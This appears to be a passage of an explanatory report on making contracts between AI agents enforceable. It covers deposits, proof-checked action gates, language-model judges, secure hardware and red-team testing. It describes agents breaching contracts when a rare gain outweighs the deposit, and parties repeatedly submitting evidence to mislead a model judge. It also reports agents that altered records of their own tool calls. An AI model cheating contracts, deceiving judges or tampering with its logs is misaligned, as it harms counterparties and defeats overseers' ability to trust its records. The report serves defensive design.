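In the ambulance example, where a car gives up 1 point to save the ambulance 100, a car that proposes the contract could charge only 10 points instead of 100 under a cap of 10, and the total reward would stay the same. But if the car had to lose 30 points by taking a detour, it would refuse, because the ambulance couldn't offer more than 10. The two would then miss out on a combined gain of 70 points.

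Capping only the signing fee wouldn't help. In the prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection gives each player −2, A could drop the fee and write a contract under which B pays 0.99 when both cooperate and 2 when B alone defects. B would still sign, cooperate and end with −1.99.

Agents can also take turns proposing. In this game the proposer gets 0 and the responder gets −2, so two agents who alternate over many deals average −1 each, as they would with an even split. They should switch roles between deals, because the total reward can fall when several agents can propose during the same game. Agents that meet only once could toss a coin beforehand to decide who proposes, which gives each an expected reward of −1, although one of them still ends up with −2.

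None of this protects outsiders, such as the customers of two shops that agree to keep prices high. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, suggest that an enforcement system could require extra approval or disclosure for some contracts. Somebody would then have to decide which contracts, and the parties would lose some confidentiality.

### How large must a deposit be?

The usual defence against breach is a deposit that an agent loses if someone catches it. Let $G$ be the gain from a breach, $p$ the probability of detection and $D$ the deposit. A selfish agent keeps its word if

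$$pD > G, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad D > \frac{G}{p}.$$

If the gain is 10 and the chance of detection is 20%, the deposit must be above 50. With a deposit of 60, a breach costs the agent 12 on average, more than the 10 it gains. If a caught agent must also return the 10, it keeps the gain only 80% of the time, so a deposit above 40 is enough.

Honest agents sometimes lose their deposits by mistake. If this happens with probability $f$, honesty costs $fD$ on average, and the condition becomes

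$$D > \frac{G}{p - f}.$$

If $f$ is 5%, the deposit in the example must be above 67 instead of 50. An honest agent that deposits 70 then loses 3.50 per deal on average, so it will avoid deals worth less than 3.50 to it. A deposit can work only if cheats lose theirs more often than honest agents do. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking whether a company trained an AI model as agreed, relies on the same condition.

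Detection rates for AI agents vary widely. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a deposit system for promises such as "this agent will email only people on this list". It works as follows:

1. The company that provides the agent puts money into a smart contract.
2. Software records each action the agent takes and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so that nobody can change the record unnoticed.
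3. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a bond, which goes to the company if the claim fails.
4. The company has three days to give the record to an independent verifier. If it doesn't, the user wins.

They tested the checks on runs by several agents. In most of the runs with violations, an attacker had hijacked the agent. They also tested fuller records, in which the agent's software logs things like the user's permission in a standard format instead of leaving them in the conversation. The last column below shows the formula's result for a gain of 10.

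| Test | Violations detected | False alarms | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests, existing records | 63.6% | 6.7% | 17.6 |
| All tests, fuller records where available | 79.8% | 7.4% | 13.8 |
| Customer service by one model, existing records | 16.3% | 0% | 61.5 |
| Customer service by one model, fuller records | 62.6% | 0% | 16.0 |

Better records can therefore replace most of a deposit, and they add little delay or expense. Recording and signing took less than 80 milliseconds per action, and blockchain fees were less than 1 cent per session.

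The deposits in the table are probably too low because they assume that users file a claim after every violation. If users claim only half the time, deposits must be twice as large. An agent that cheats deliberately would also choose the violation that is hardest to detect. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, estimates that its lightest checks would almost never detect manipulated timing, while its strictest would detect it more than 90% of the time.

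Users can cheat too. In the example with a deposit of 70 and false alarms in 5% of honest deals, a user who files a claim after every honest deal wins an average of 3.50 per claim. The bond must be above about 3.70 to make this unprofitable, but a bond that large may discourage some users with good claims.

### Why rare, large gains defeat fixed deposits

The deposit has to be based on the largest gain an agent might see, not the average. Suppose a breach is usually worth 10, but once in a thousand deals it is worth 10,000. The average is about 20, so with 20% detection a designer might set the deposit slightly above 100. An agent that can see the gain beforehand will keep its word in the ordinary deals and break it in the rare one, risking an expected loss of about 20 for a gain of 10,000.

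A deposit above 50,000 would prevent this. But if each deal ties up the deposit for a week, it costs about 48 per deal at 5% annual interest, nearly five times the usual gain from cheating. The relay incident of 2023 showed the same weakness in a fixed penalty.

Many small breaches at once cause a similar problem. Hua and colleagues illustrate their system with a reserve of 1 ether and a payout of 0.1 ether per claim, which covers only ten claims at a time. If a company gained 0.05 ether from each of 100 simultaneous breaches, it would make 5 ether and lose at most 1. The company could also trigger violations in its own sessions and claim the reserve before real users did. Hua and colleagues expect this to work only once, because everyone can see that the reserve is gone, but that may be enough for a company that plans to disappear.

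Splitting a deal into stages sometimes helps. If a seller delivers 10,000 points' worth of data in 1,000 parts and the buyer pays for each before getting the next, neither side can gain much from a single breach. This doesn't work for anything that has to change hands all at once, such as a house.

### Blocking a breach before it happens

Rare gains matter less if the agent can't break the agreement. Ciliberto and colleagues propose running the agent inside an "Airlock", software that controls its access to payments, documents and other tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

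In one example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits the budget to €2,000, allows the family's passport to be sent only to the right consulate, and requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but it can't prove that the hotel has the required rating, so the booking doesn't go through. Once the agency's agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the Airlock releases €300 from escrow, and the family can't withhold the money.

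The Airlock requires no information about the agent's underlying model or goals. The agent has to find a proof, which is hard, but checking it is easy. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that even a malicious agent can't break the contract, provided that the Airlock works as designed and outside services behave as the contract assumes. For example, the trip can still fail if a hotel cancels a confirmed room.

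Most of the effort goes into writing the contract in a formal language and finding the proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues expect reusable templates and AI provers to make both easier, but leave it to later work to measure whether agents can find the proofs in time and without using too many resources.

### Who fills the gaps in a contract?

A system that blocks every breach still enforces bad terms. The parties might require a flight and a hotel but forget to require matching dates, and an agent could then satisfy the contract by booking a useless trip.

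*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can't avoid such gaps by writing longer contracts. The parties can't foresee everything, each extra term costs money to write and enforce, and courts can't verify some facts. One party may also notice a gap and say nothing because it stands to profit. Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop.

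Human contracts work despite their gaps because they include implied terms. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She expects that if she broke it, she would have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

Rigid code has the same weakness. A smart contract that pays when a courier scans 100 pounds of peas will pay for rotten ones, and it may penalise a seller who can't deliver because of a hurricane. A judge can consider the contract's purpose, but costs more and is harder to predict.

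The parties can let code settle ordinary deals and a judge settle disputes. Suppose code settles 2% of the pea contracts wrongly, with an average loss of $200, so mistakes cost an average of $4 per contract. At $10 per review, having a judge review every contract would cost more than the mistakes, but reviewing only the disputed 5% would cost an average of 50 cents per contract.

Contracts can also make gaming less attractive by paying less for what is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair, which gives them a reason to invent faults. A fixed salary would remove that reason, but also some of the incentive to work. In the Cleanup example, a lower payment would avoid this tradeoff, because it could stop the dumping trick and still reward honest cleaning.

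### What if the judge is a model that agents can mislead?

A language model can judge disputes cheaply enough for small deals. The judge model in Wyse and colleagues' board game rarely approved a wrong move, but the moves were simple and the players weren't trying to trick it.

Other disputes are harder. Hua and colleagues had three language models label whether agents had broken their rules. The majority verdict agreed with human reviewers in 27 of 30 customer-service cases and 24 of 30 office tasks. It was therefore wrong by the human standard in 10% to 20% of cases, even though nobody was trying to mislead the models.

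A party that does want to mislead the judge can try different evidence until something works. Suppose a model wrongly approves a bad hotel 10% of the time, and each new set of photos and reviews amounts to a fresh attempt. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one approval is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that, before anyone signs, the parties should fix which model will act as judge, what instructions it will get and what evidence it will see. Its first verdict should stand unless the contract allows a review. The parties can also test the judge beforehand on borderline cases and on descriptions written to mislead it. These rules limit how often a party can try to mislead the judge, but a party that knows which model will be used can still practise on a private copy.

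The judge also needs evidence the agent can't alter. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Investigators found that OpenAI's agents had altered the recorded results of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Signed records make such changes detectable, but only if separate software writes each record before the agent can access it.

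### Sealed messages

The simplest protection against a dishonest block producer or mediator is to hide information until it is too late to misuse it. An agent adds a long random number to its message, then publishes a sealed commitment, a short fingerprint of the two that fixes the message without revealing it. Without the random number, others could find a simple message, such as a price, by trying every possibility. The agent later publishes the message and the random number, and anyone can check them against the fingerprint.

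On the token exchange described earlier, a block producer made $25 by reading a user's order and buying first. If the user seals the order and reveals it only after the blockchain has fixed its place in the queue, the producer doesn't know whether to buy or sell. But the user then has to wait longer and pay for a second transaction. The user could also refuse to reveal the order if the price has moved, so the exchange would need to require a deposit to discourage this. Sealing doesn't stop a producer from leaving the order out of the block.

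Sun and colleagues point out that sealed commitments also help in auctions, where a dishonest auctioneer could otherwise add a fake bid after seeing the real ones. Sealed commitments would also stop the mediator from selling traffic signals. Each driver would publish a sealed random number, then both would reveal their numbers, and the sum would determine the signal. Neither driver could control the result, and the mediator would have no signals to sell. The driver who reveals second could still refuse if the result is unfavourable, so this too requires a penalty for refusing.

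### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can show which program is running on another company's computer, which sealed messages don't do. The processor runs the program in encrypted memory that the computer's operator can't read or change, and signs a statement of which software it loaded. The other side checks the signature against the manufacturer's key. The parties to an Airlock contract would verify the Airlock's software in the same way.

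Protection for AI models has improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 chips did not encrypt their own memory or the direct links between chips. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the newer Blackwell chips protect the model and its data in both places. Protection also now slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and almost none for one with 70 billion.

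The greater drawback is having to trust the hardware. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a machine can extract the key it uses to sign these statements. *πCreds* (2026) notes that this completely invalidates the guarantee, and that manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. In a contract between two companies, the machine's owner may be the one with a reason to cheat, so the machine should be in a data centre that neither controls.

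### Proving which model ran

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model, then attaches to each answer a proof that this model produced it. The other side can check the proof without seeing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compiles the overhead that developers report for such systems. The tests used different hardware and levels of security, so the figures show only rough magnitudes.

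| System | Model | Reported cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds to process 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Up to 174 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second |

If Attestable's figure is accurate, proofs would be practical for everyday deals, but the figure comes from the vendor's blog and has not been peer reviewed. At zkLLM's speed, an agent would need more than 13 minutes to prove one long step of reasoning.

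Older estimates of proving time were much higher. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, which assumes that each new token adds 803 seconds. Xia and colleagues explain that recent systems avoid most of this work by proving the whole answer at once.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that checks the calculation only along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, preparing the evidence takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM. The evidence is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and a partial check presumably misses some cheating that a full proof would rule out.

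Such a proof must also cover the model's instructions, as must the copy-matching described earlier, so it is often easier to prove only what a short payment program did.

### Testing with agents that try to cheat

Before release, developers can train agents to look for exploits. They could keep a contract fixed and reward an attacking agent for every point it earns beyond what an honest agent would get. The attacker should also be able to take actions that the contract doesn't mention. In Cleanup, for example, it could discover the dumping trick only if the simulation let agents dump waste.

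The learning systems SquirRL and Lanturn have found attacks on blockchains, so such a search can work. Sun and colleagues call for tests of cooperative AI with real incentives and hostile participants. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant do a similar search while a contract is being drafted, looking for outcomes that satisfy the contract but that its parties wouldn't want, such as the flight and hotel on different dates.

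A failed search for exploits gives limited reassurance. If an attacker finds nothing in 300 independent attempts, developers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%, because an attacker with a 1% success rate would succeed at least once in about 95% of such tests. But that bound doesn't apply to a stronger attacker or one with other options. A success rate well below 1% could also still be disastrous on a contract that a million agents use.

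After fixing a flaw, developers should run the honest agents again, because automated repairs can block an attack by breaking the contract for everyone. Ciliberto and colleagues likewise recommend reporting how much useful work a safeguard allows as well as how many violations it prevents.

### Identity, certificates and reversals

Most of these defences work better if someone can find the person or company behind an agent. Chan and colleagues propose several kinds of shared infrastructure for this:

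- **Identity binding** links an agent to a legal person or company, so that deleting the agent doesn't end its owner's obligations. It reduces privacy, though an intermediary could keep the name secret unless a dispute arises.
- **Certificates** would tell others which tools an agent can use or who has tested it. They are only as good as whoever issues them. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which websites with a well-known privacy certificate were less trustworthy than those without it.
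- **Incident reports** would let agents and people warn others about exploits. Attackers could flood the system with false reports.
- **Rollbacks** would reverse an agent's actions after a mistake or a hijacking. They could make owners less careful.

Rollbacks also weaken commitments, since a payment that the buyer can reverse is worth less to the seller. Chan and colleagues suggest that the parties could agree beforehand to reverse a deal only if an independent party finds that one agent manipulated the other. Reversal would then be a term of the contract, and the independent party would need the same safeguards as any other judge.

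Parts of this infrastructure already exist for people. Companies offer escrow, banks reverse fraudulent payments, and US law lets customers dispute fraudulent card charges. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Google rent out secure hardware. Deposits that back AI agents' promises are at an earlier stage. Hua and colleagues tested their system on Base, a working blockchain built on top of Ethereum, with 16 claims over 13 sessions. The test shows that the software can settle claims, but not how it would perform when companies and users try to cheat it.

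### Who pays when a contract is exploited?

An agent generally can't owe compensation, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the people or companies behind it may still be liable. But Hua and colleagues report that the business terms OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2025 cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If a customer pays $200 a month and an agent loses $50,000 in a flawed contract, the customer can normally recover at most $2,400 from the AI company.

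The loss might instead fall on the agent's user, the author of the contract or the operator of the enforcement system. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties list every assumption the contract depends on and who is responsible if it fails. For instance, they could agree that the payment service covers the loss if it charges more than the agreed limit.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from economics the result that control over an asset should go to whichever party makes the most important decisions that a contract can't specify. This suggests, by analogy, that when the contract doesn't settle who is liable for a loss, liability should fall on the party that could most easily have prevented it. If a relay fails to check a commitment, that party would be the relay's operator, although strict liability might discourage anyone from running a relay.

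*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, would limit an operator's liability to a bond posted in advance if its agent stayed within approved limits, and leave liability uncapped if the agent exceeded them. Operators would then have a strong reason to keep their agents within the limits, even when a breach offered a small chance of a very large gain. But an operator can't pay more than it owns, so victims of the largest losses would still need insurance or a deposit to be sure of compensation.
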